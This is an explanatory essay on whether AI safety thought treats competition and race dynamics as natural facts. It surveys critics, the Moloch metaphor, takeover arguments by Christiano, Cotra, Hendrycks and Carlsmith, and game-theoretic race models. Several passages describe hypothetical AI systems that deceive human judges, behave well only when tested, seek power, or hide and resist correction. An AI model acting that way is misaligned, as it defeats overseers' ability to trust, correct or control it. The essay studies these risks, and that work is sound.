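# Whether AI safety thought treats market competition and race dynamics as natural facts

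## What does it mean to say that AI safety takes competition for granted?

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of its technical work concerns alignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines as the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A good part of this work is motivated by fear of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about advanced AI as a threat to human survival, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned this worry into a list of technical problems. Dario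 Amodei, who co-wrote that paper, now runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and they compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Much AI safety reasoning starts from the premise that these companies are racing, as are the United States and China, so anyone who stopped would only hand the lead to someone else. Critics, many of them from political economy (the study of how law, ownership and power shape markets and are shaped by them), argue that AI safety thinkers have mistaken a political arrangement for a fact of nature, since people made this competition and could remake it.

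### How a race to the bottom works

Suppose two trucking firms serve the same customers. At first, both let their drivers sleep properly, they split the work evenly, and the roads are reasonably safe. Then one firm cuts its drivers' sleep, delivers sooner and takes customers from the other. The second firm cuts sleep too, to win them back. The firms again split the work evenly, but now all the drivers are tired. Both firms would prefer the old situation, but neither can restore it alone, because the first to let its drivers rest would lose customers. This is a race to the bottom, in which every party ends up with less safety than all of them would have preferred.

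The worry about AI is similar, with safety testing in place of sleep. Race dynamics is the usual name for a situation in which each developer moves faster, or spends less on safety, because it expects its rivals to do the same. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, lists competitive dynamics as a separate risk, on the grounds that developers or states in a hurry are more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems.

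In the example, tired drivers crash into people who have no stake in either firm. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls mostly on people other than the one who causes it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create, and this weakens their reason to spend money on preventing harm.

Competition does not always work against safety, though. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, conceded in a forum discussion that competition will reward safety where it is critical to winning. But he distinguished the safety of a product for its buyer from the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world. A customer who finds a coding assistant unreliable can switch to another, but a slightly lower chance of a global catastrophe is much harder to sell, since people who bought nothing would benefit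 equally. Anthropic's leaders have hoped for a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety and one company's good practice leads the others to improve theirs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also treats the harmful outcome as conditional, since liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change it.

Many countries limit how long a truck driver may stay at the wheel, so real trucking firms mostly don't have to agree on limits among themselves. Without abolishing the trucking market, these laws stop firms from gaining an advantage by cutting drivers' sleep, or at least make cheating expensive. The firms still compete on price and service, often fiercely.

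### "Are competing" and "must compete"

Naturalization means treating an arrangement that people made and could change as if it were a fact of nature. It is easy to confuse with description. "AI companies are competing" is a description that anyone can check against release dates, hiring and spending, and few critics deny it. The claim that AI companies must compete is about what is possible, and it is ambiguous. It may mean that under present laws and with present investors, no company can slow down alone without losing ground. It may also mean that companies would race under any laws and any investors, and only this second meaning naturalizes the competition.

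Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two readings. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They were not treating competition as a natural fact, because "unilaterally" limits the claim to companies slowing down alone, and they also asked the US government to help build tools for slowing down together.

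Other passages look more like what the critics have in mind. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* calls the creation of powerful AI "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor" and the idea of substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a scholar of digital culture, objects to this way of speaking. He writes that executives talk "as if technological development were a natural force rather than a human choice", and he calls the habit a "naturalization of progress".

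Yet Amodei's essay takes only some competition for granted. He treated the technology itself as given, along with the refusal of authoritarian states to stop building it. But shortly after the line about the transistor, he proposed that a common legal framework could handle the race among companies in democratic countries. So judging whether a writer treats competition as natural requires asking which competition they mean, and between whom.

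### Four claims in one complaint

Critics often combine four claims into one complaint, as O'Sullivan's essay does. The claims are easier to judge separately, because evidence for one may not support another.

The first claim is that AI safety arguments hold competition fixed. Readers can test this by checking whether competition ever varies in the arguments. Sometimes it plainly doesn't. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Anthropic explains its own existence as a bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. This argument starts from the premise that powerful AI is coming and leaves out anything that might make its arrival depend on somebody's decision.

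Other work does vary competition. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn built a mathematical model of companies racing toward human-level AI, which the University of Chicago describes in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. They found that as more companies enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety. The number of competitors is only one part of market structure, which also includes who owns the firms, how they share prizes and which rules bind them. A model can vary one part while holding the rest fixed, and this one assumes that companies see enormous value in being first.

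The second claim is that people could change the competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, bases it on the observation that regulations shape market incentives and so reward some uses of a technology and punish others. This is hard to dispute as a general statement, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes the trajectory of AI as "not fixed". But settling whether the claim holds for AI would require cases in which governments changed a comparable contest, and a reason to think AI resembles them. The answer may also differ between domestic and international competition, because the US Congress can bind both OpenAI and Anthropic, while no legislature can bind both American and Chinese companies. If the second claim were false, the first would no longer be a criticism, since AI safety would be right to treat the competition as fixed.

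The third claim is that treating competition as fixed helps to keep it going, because people act on the belief and so make it true, or truer. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that each country's investment in AI looks like aggressive intent to the other and prompts more investment in reply. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may not be racing now but may feel compelled to if talk of a race takes hold. This is probably the hardest of the four claims to test, because profit and military rivalry would push companies and states in the same direction even if nobody used the word "race". The critics therefore need to find decisions that would have gone differently without the belief.

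The fourth claim is that the assumption serves the companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a nation must give up safety oversight to win, and finds that companies and governments use it to justify dismantling rules. Karpf makes a narrower charge, that Amodei's proposals for slowing AI all happen to benefit Anthropic. But a belief can serve a company's interests and still be true. Benefiting from a proposal also doesn't prove a motive, and Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is probably genuine. Companies may not always gain from the belief that nobody can stop the race. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may want industry-wide rules, because common constraints relieve the pressure on each of them to sacrifice safety for speed.

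### The Californian ideology

Critics connect this to an older argument about Silicon Valley. In 1995, *The Californian Ideology*, by Barbrook and Cameron, described an outlook shared by writers, hackers, capitalists and artists on the American West Coast, which combined the hippies' faith in liberating technology with the entrepreneurs' faith in free markets. Barbrook and Cameron thought the two were reconciled by technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and changes society as it does. In the free-market version, a government that interfered with technology or markets was defying the laws of nature. They cited the executive editor of *Wired* magazine, who naturalized the market quite literally by equating its "invisible hand" with Darwinian evolution. They replied that the US government had paid for almost all of the internet's development in its first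 twenty years, and that IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the Defense Department asked for one. Today's critics see the same determinism when a company leader calls powerful AI inevitable. *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time* (Kessler, 2024) uses Barbrook and Cameron's method to criticize longtermism, the view that people alive now have a duty to benefit the potentially enormous number of people in the future, and notes that donors sympathetic to that view supplied much of Anthropic's early funding.

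The label fits AI safety only in part. Faith in free markets is much stronger among effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible and without constraint. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) considers their trust in markets to guide technology the most worrying part of their beliefs. Many people in AI safety want nearly the opposite, since they ask for regulation. If they have inherited anything from the Californian ideology, it is determinism, and even AI executives do not all share that. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analyzed 14 texts that AI leaders published between 2017 and 2025, and found claims of inevitable progress in the dominant narrative but a wide range of positions across the group. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds the assumption of a predetermined future in the writings of accelerationists,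 people who warn of extinction, and some critical scholars, who regard reform as futile.

### Whose views count as "AI safety thought"

"AI safety thought" is a loose term. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critical work, draws on a description of the field as a community with shared commitments and methods and overlapping sources of money. This description is partly right, and it helps explain why outsiders see one body of opinion. But the community is split on competition, and at least four groups within it matter for the dispute.

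Company leaders such as Amodei have to justify building the technology they warn about. Academic modelers such as Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues study what rivals would do under stated assumptions, and can change those assumptions. Forum writers argue with both groups on blogs and sites such as LessWrong. One of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, makes nearly the same objection as the critics, but from inside the field. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he complained that Amodei "essentially affirms his commitment to racing" by declaring that others will go ahead regardless.

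Campaigners for a pause go further and ask governments or companies to stop the most advanced work. They published a prominent open letter in 2023. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but by September 2026 he too wanted a slower pace.

These quarrels rest on a disagreement about what the winner of a race would get. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people who expect the first builder of superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best human minds in every domain) to gain overwhelming power from people who expect humanity to lose control of it. Both camps expect rapid progress. The first assumes that the builders can keep the system under control, so it sees racing as a prudent way to avoid the disaster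 of coming second. If the second camp is right, it makes no difference who comes first, because humanity loses control either way.

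## Where does competition enter the arguments that AI is dangerous?

Fear of rivals may explain why somebody would build a superintelligent AI before knowing how to control it. Most well-known arguments that AI is dangerous include this fear, but they depend on it to very different degrees. Some authors assume that companies will race and work out what would follow. Others forecast a race, so events could prove them wrong. A few claim that competition of a certain kind always destroys whatever does not help the competitors to win, which comes closest to treating competition as a natural fact.

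### Multipolar traps

Much of the vocabulary comes from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), he described a series of "multipolar traps". A race to the bottom, like the one between the two trucking firms, is one such trap. Alexander uses Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, to represent whatever drives people into these traps.

One example is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Every farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month, and if all the farmers install one, each farm earns $700. But if one farmer then switches off the filter, that farmer earns $999 and the others earn $699. Switching off always saves a farmer $300 and costs the same farmer only $1, so the others follow, and profits fall back to zero.

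The trap works only if nobody can make the farmers keep their filters on. Alexander acknowledged this political exception to his law in another example, in which parents take second jobs to outbid one another for houses near good schools. He wrote that they are stuck "absent a government literally willing to ban second jobs".

Alexander was gloomier about the long run. He thought that spare resources, physical limits and the need to please workers and customers restrain competition today, and that technology could remove these restraints. He also warned that an authority strong enough to end every trap might become a tyranny. He hoped for a "Gardener", a superintelligent AI with human values and enough power to end destructive competition permanently. In his view, AI could therefore make the traps much worse or abolish them.

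Other bloggers doubted that the traps are so hard to escape. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander apparently assumed completely selfish behavior, and suggests that 95 percent selfishness would give niceness a chance. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that people who despair over these traps imagine something close to perfect competition, where anyone who sacrifices something to act decently loses to someone who doesn't. Real competitors usually have some slack. Whether AI companies have any is a factual question, and the fish farm example is a poor guide to it. A thousand farmers would struggle to reach an agreement, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and each answers to some government.

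### Racing as a forecast and as an assumption

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a more limited claim. *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways humanity could lose control. In one, people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure, such as profits or reported crime, and the measurements gradually stop reflecting what people wanted. Police forces, for instance, might reduce complaints by suppressing them. Society becomes too complicated for human reasoning to correct.

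Christiano uses competition to explain why nobody stops this. Some states may brake, he wrote, "but they will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". This forecast is about states that brake alone. It could fail if enough states braked together, or if those that pressed ahead damaged themselves badly enough to lose their advantage.

Christiano's other catastrophe begins in training. Developers search through huge numbers of possible systems and keep those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because doing its job is a good way to gain influence. Developers may select such a system without noticing, even if only one company existed. Christiano counted competition among the possible restraints, writing that influence-seekers come to dominate "unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them".

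When readers proposed other scenarios, Christiano replied that he wanted people to separate objections to there being any risk from objections to aggravating factors such as war or very fast progress. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that one could remove almost every factor he was about to list and "you'd be left with some risk".

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, treated racing as an assumption rather than a forecast in her 2022 report, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. The assumption, which she called "racing forward", is that companies train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat humanity. She also assumed that companies train models on many tasks using human feedback and make only basic efforts at safety.

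In Cotra's scenario, human judges sometimes reward a model that has misled them into thinking it did well. The model learns to pursue reward, or something else that honest behavior does not always serve, and eventually it has both the ability and a reason to seize control. Racing explains why the company reaches that point so soon, but the training rewards deception because the judges make mistakes. The racing assumption also concerns what companies do, whatever their reasons, so an overconfident company with no rivals would satisfy it.

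In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues focus on competition between AI and people for roles in society. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Once AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests. For example, a government funded by taxes on automated companies depends less on its citizens' cooperation.

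Here the important competitors are the users of AI. A law firm replaces its junior staff because other firms have done so, and a state automates its army because its neighbors have. This is again mostly a forecast. Slowing down the frontier AI companies would only postpone the outcome, which could happen even if a single supplier sold everyone the same cautious, obedient model. Without competition among users, some would still replace people to save money, but those who preferred to keep them could afford to.

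### Does natural selection apply to AI companies?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, came closest to treating competition as literally a natural process. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that evolution will shape AI systems much as it shaped animals. He predicted that companies will hand more and more decisions to AI systems because these are cheaper and faster than people, and that companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted". He also argued that the systems that spread furthest will tend to be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of humans, whether or not they intend to.

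He took his conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who held that natural selection occurs wherever a population has these properties:

- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

The conditions for natural selection don't include genes. AI systems differ because customers want different things from them. Developers build new systems out of earlier code, data and designs, and they imitate the systems that succeed. Hendrycks concluded that selection is "assured given basic conditions", leaving only its intensity open. He added that the intensity depends on how fast AI systems adapt, how many different ones exist and how fiercely companies and countries compete.

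Behind the conditions stands the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

In this equation, z is how much of the trait each system has, w is how many copies or imitations it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance term is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term covers changes during copying, such as when engineers retrain a model. The equation is true of any such population, so Hendrycks could apply it outside biology. For the same reason, it does not determine which traits will spread.

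Suppose that half of all AI agents break the law when they can get away with it, and half never do. If companies make 1.2 copies of each lawbreaker for every copy of a law-abiding agent, lawbreakers make up about 86 percent of the population after ten rounds. If fines and recalls reduce that ratio to 0.8, Lewontin's conditions still hold, but lawbreakers make up only about 10 percent.

Regulated firms can also meet the conditions for selection. Aircraft makers sell different designs, develop new models from old ones and imitate what sells. The US Federal Aviation Administration must approve each design before it enters service, which removes some variants before airlines can choose them. Hendrycks himself held up this system as an example for AI, and reported that deaths in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95 percent in twenty years. Selection among aircraft continued under this system,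 but building a dangerous aircraft was no longer a good way to compete.

The conditions alone do not show that AI systems will become dangerous. Hendrycks's argument also requires that laws and buyers fail to make dangerous systems unprofitable. He gave reasons to expect this. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cut emissions only during tests, and a capable AI system might also behave well only when tested. AI systems may also go through many generations while a regulator is still drafting a rule. These are good reasons for worry, but they concern the quality of enforcement, and no law of evolution guarantees that enforcement will fail.

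The clearest example of treating competition as natural is in an appendix. Biologists call it artificial selection when a breeder chooses which animals reproduce. Hendrycks set aside the distinction between artificial and natural selection for AI, arguing that people usually choose whatever keeps them competitive, and concluded that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". By this reasoning, a manager's decision to skip a safety test counts as a natural event, even though a change in liability law might reverse it.

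Yet Hendrycks did not think that competition had to continue. He wrote that worldwide coordination "could prevent competitive struggles and thwart natural selection", and he urged companies and nations to "extinguish competitive pressures". He also attacked technology leaders who regard an AI takeover as natural or inevitable. He treated only the result of competition as law-like. Summaries can easily omit these qualifications. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on the paper, presents it as "an unfortunate truth" that AIs will simply be fitter than humans. But fitness depends on the environment, and people set many of the rules under which AIs compete.

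### One argument with and without rivals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the case for danger into steps, which lets us examine how the argument changes without competition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) asks whether AI systems might permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The systems it considers outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or military strategy, make plans, and understand what they could do with power. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps hold. Only some of the reasons behind the steps depend on rivals.

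| Step | Carlsmith's probability | What rivals add | What remains without rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost by 2070 | 65% | More money and more haste | The same technology, probably later |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Fear of falling behind | Profit, medical cures, prestige |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | Willingness to use a system despite known doubts | Technical difficulty, and tests that miss the problem |
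| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Pressure on careful companies to follow careless ones | Mistakes and overconfidence |
| The problem grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Reluctance to pay for safer but weaker systems | Systems that hide or resist correction |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's future potential | 95% | Nothing | The same judgment |

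The probabilities multiply to about 5 percent. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022, and he warned readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers.

Competition may lead a company to release an AI system that its managers know is risky. For example, a new system might pass most of its tests, though some engineers suspect that it would seek power in unusual circumstances. If a rival plans to release a similar system next month, the company would lose customers and perhaps its lead by waiting, whereas releasing the system would add a little to a danger that falls mostly on other people. The choice could be starker in war. Hendrycks imagined commanders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they give AI weapons more autonomy, and a 100 percent chance of losing the war if they refuse.

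If no rival existed, or if an enforced rule made everyone wait equally long, the company would lose only a few months' revenue by testing further, and the commanders would have no war to lose. Most of these deliberate gambles would disappear. Some would remain, because a monopolist also wants profits and most of the harm from a catastrophe would still fall on others. Carlsmith compared advanced AI to a breed of chimpanzee cleverer than humans and able to design vaccines. Even without a rival, people in a pandemic would want to use the chimpanzees to save lives, despite the danger.

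Removing competition would do much less to prevent honest mistakes. Managers may believe a system is safe because it behaved perfectly in every test. But it may have been deceiving them, or it may have behaved well only until it met circumstances nobody had thought to test. More time would help if better tests could find the fault, and competition often takes that time away. If nobody knows how to find the fault, a company that takes more time will make the same mistake later.

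Carlsmith did not estimate the risk without competition, but multiplying the probabilities of his steps shows how much could depend on it. If removing rivals made each of the three steps from building unsafe systems to disempowerment a quarter less likely, the total risk would fall from about 5 percent to about 2 percent. If it made each of them half as likely, the total would be about 0.6 percent. Competition could therefore account for most of the danger in this argument, even though every step remains possible without it.

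The number of developers affects the risk even without a race. If twenty companies each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64 percent. Carlsmith argued more generally that more developers mean more chances for somebody to be careless or overconfident. The companies' errors may not be independent, though, because companies that share methods may also share mistakes. A rule that removed the pressure to hurry but let each company judge its own systems would leave this problem in place.

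He was also unsure how bad the racing would be, so his premise about competition is a hesitant forecast. He noted that drug companies compete hard to be first without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces prevent one. He contrasted abstract game theory with "the concrete mess of social and political reality", and pointed out that people have held back from human cloning and built less nuclear power than they could have. But he remained pessimistic about international coordination on AI, citing climate change.

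### Arguments that need no race

The older picture of AI catastrophe does not involve competition. In Bostrom's example, a single powerful AI pursues a badly chosen goal, such as making paperclips, and takes over the world because power helps it achieve that goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps its claims onto Carlsmith's premises, includes a similar central claim, that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. This claim is about how such systems would behave, so it would be just as true or false if one careful government built them all.

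Such a system could also arise without a company eager to sell it. Carlsmith allowed that scientific curiosity alone might lead people to build one, or that it might escape from a laboratory while its developers were still testing it. Neither event requires rivalry, though rivalry makes both more likely, if only because people in a hurry guard laboratories less well.

Competition can even make some of these stories less likely. Hendrycks thought that an AI obsessed with paperclips would do poorly in a world full of AI systems without that obsession, and he proposed that groups of cooperating AIs might restrain a dangerous one. A world with a single developer lacks that protection. In his own optimistic story, one company dominates the market, so its researchers decide what nearly all human-level AI is like. The story ends well because the researchers are trustworthy and power does not corrupt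 them, but Hendrycks considered it highly improbable.

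## What do formal models of an AI race hold fixed?

Researchers have built mathematical models of an AI race to work out when rivals would cut corners on safety. A small game shows how such models work and how much the outcome can depend on a number the players cannot change.

Two companies compete to build a powerful AI system, and the prize is worth 100. Each company can be careful or fast. If both act alike, they split the prize evenly. If only one is fast, it takes a share q, and the careful company gets the rest. Each fast company also adds a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything, including the prize. If both are fast, the prize therefore survives with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. This is what one company can expect to receive:

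| Its choice and its rival's | If q = 0.90 | If q = 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, against a careful rival | 50 | 50 |
| Fast, against a careful rival | 0.9 × 90 = 81 | 0.9 × 54 = 48.6 |
| Careful, against a fast rival | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 46 = 41.4 |
| Fast, against a fast rival | 0.81 × 50 = 40.5 | 0.81 × 50 = 40.5 |

When q is 0.90, a company does better by being fast whatever its rival does, so both companies race and each gets 40.5 instead of 50. When q is 0.54, a lead is worth less. A company then does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so there is no race, even though the companies are as selfish and the technology is as dangerous as before.

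In the narrow range between these cases, where q is between 0.55 and about 0.556, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Each does best by copying the other, so two careful companies would stay careful and two fast ones would stay fast. A greater danger widens this range, which would run from 0.65 to about 0.71 if each fast company added a 30 percent risk.

A bigger prize would not change the companies' choices in this game, because every number in the table would grow in proportion. Their choices depend on how the prize is divided, which in a real market depends partly on rules. If customers can easily take their data and software to another supplier, a late company can still win them over, and q is small. Exclusive contracts and patents make q larger. Anyone who concludes from q = 0.90 that companies are bound to race has therefore already assumed the market rules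 that produce the race.

### Racing to the precipice

Later modelers still refer to a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagined n teams trying to build the first true AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
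- The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

A high μ means that skill mostly decides the race, while a low μ means that a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

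Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally safe rival, is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en)

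or total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If enmity falls by half, two teams become perfectly safe, and the risk with five drops to 60 percent.

The risk is higher when teams know more. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give a risk of zero if the teams know nothing about their capabilities, about 33 percent if each knows only its own, and about 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking more risks, and a leader also takes more risks when it sees a rival close behind.

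More teams usually mean more danger, but extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and about 1.3 percent for five.

Enmity, e, measures how much worse it is for a team to lose than to win, which depends a good deal on market structure. A company would have a lower e if it owned shares in its rival or was entitled to part of the winner's profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* builds on the model to study such sharing. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggested building trust, merging teams and agreeing on common aims. They thought people could do little about μ, "since this is largely determined by the technology", but immediately proposed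 steering research toward approaches where risk-taking brings little advantage. So they treated almost every number in the model as something people might change, but they held the race itself fixed, with one team winning and nobody earning anything along the way.

### Developers who copy the winners

The teams in that model calculate their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which participants tend to imitate whoever has done well. The race has many rounds, with a small benefit in each and a large prize at the end. Safe developers take precautions that reduce their gains in every round. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move s times as fast, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their winnings. A third kind of developer starts safely and then copies its rival's last move.

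When the final prize is close and is much larger than everything earned on the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds for p, the risk that an unsafe developer has a setback and loses its winnings. Two unsafe developers reach the prize s times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Both would be better off safe if (1 − p)s is less than 1, which means that p is above 1 − 1/s. Imitation favors safety only if p is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent.

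In a short race, if the risk of disaster from unsafe development is below 33 percent, unsafe development spreads and developers are better off for it. Above 78 percent, safe development spreads without regulation. Between those thresholds, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would gain from safety, and the paper argues that a short race needs safety regulation only in this range. The range widens with more developers, because one unsafe developer is enough to win. In a long race, where the prize is far off, safe development usually spreads without regulation, and regulators might have to encourage risk-taking where the danger is small.

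Policymakers should be careful about applying these zones to catastrophes, because Han and colleagues measured social welfare by the developers' average payoff. Even in their version where a setback hits every developer in the race, people outside the race do not count. A 30 percent chance of disaster can therefore fall in what they called the "innovation zone". The model's imitation rule is also an assumption about behavior, though *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) later reported that people made similar choices in a laboratory.

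### Does adding competitors make a race more dangerous?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), with the number of companies as its main variable. In the model, adding companies shifts resources from safety to speed, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. The industry then builds AGI faster, and that AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

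The model also has a critical number of companies, below which a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI. When there are more companies than this, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but they race anyway.

Building AGI can be rational for a company even if it would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose that AGI has a 40 percent chance of being worth 100 to its builder and a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe worth −100 to every company. Building it has an expected value of −20, so a company without rivals would not build it. But if a rival will build it regardless, a company expects −60 if it drops out and −40 if it stays in with an even chance of winning. Both companies would still prefer that nobody built it. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that companies keep going because a catastrophe would affect them whether they took part or not.

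The critical number also matters for policy. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. In a crowded market they also make it more dangerous, but in a market with few companies they can make it safer, because each company can do more safety work alongside its research. Restricting access to computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous if mergers have left few companies. According to UChicago Harris, the research also found that a company that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down, and that a public AI project designed for safety could have a similar effect. These results hold only in some of the environments studied.

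Polborn (2025), one of the three, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger requires at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. Only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels of activity can last.

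Competition can also raise spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single supplier that sells a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit of making its model safer. Tsoy considers harms such as toxic output and misinformation, which affect customers' choices more than a small chance of global catastrophe does.

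So whether more competitors mean less safety in these models depends on what the companies compete for, who suffers the harm, and whether a newcomer brings its own resources or takes a share of what the others had.

### Can rivals slow down without being told to?

In the models so far, companies mostly choose a strategy and keep to it, though real companies watch each other and respond. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine what happens when companies can respond to each other.

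In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster from development rises as the technology advances and ends once both companies have stopped. In one version, a company's share of the market depends on its lead and on a number γ, which has the same role as q in the two-company game. If γ is 0, the companies split the market evenly whatever they do. If γ is 1, a lead of one unit gives a company about 73 percent.

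When the companies are level, a little more development raises a company's profits at the rate β + γ/2, where β is what better technology earns apart from any gain in market share. It also puts all future profits at risk. If each can see at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the rate of disaster reaches β + γ/2. With the numbers in one of the paper's examples, racing to this limit implies a 22 percent chance of disaster when γ is 0 and a 78 percent chance when γ is 1, even though the technology is identical.

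The limit depends on each company seeing the other stop. If companies take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, making disaster certain. Learning faster can sometimes hurt too, because a company that expects to find out quickly may wait for its rival to stop first. Both companies also race to disaster if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops.

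Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, then allowed companies to slow down, pause and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, lower than the companies' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle, and the danger grows as the company moves further above that level. Fudenberg and Koh call it pacing when companies keep to the safe level. A company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

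The outcome depends on a single hazard rate, which measures how dangerous racing is. Of the two patterns, only racing is stable if this rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), and only pacing is stable if it is above (1 − g)α. Between these values, both are stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

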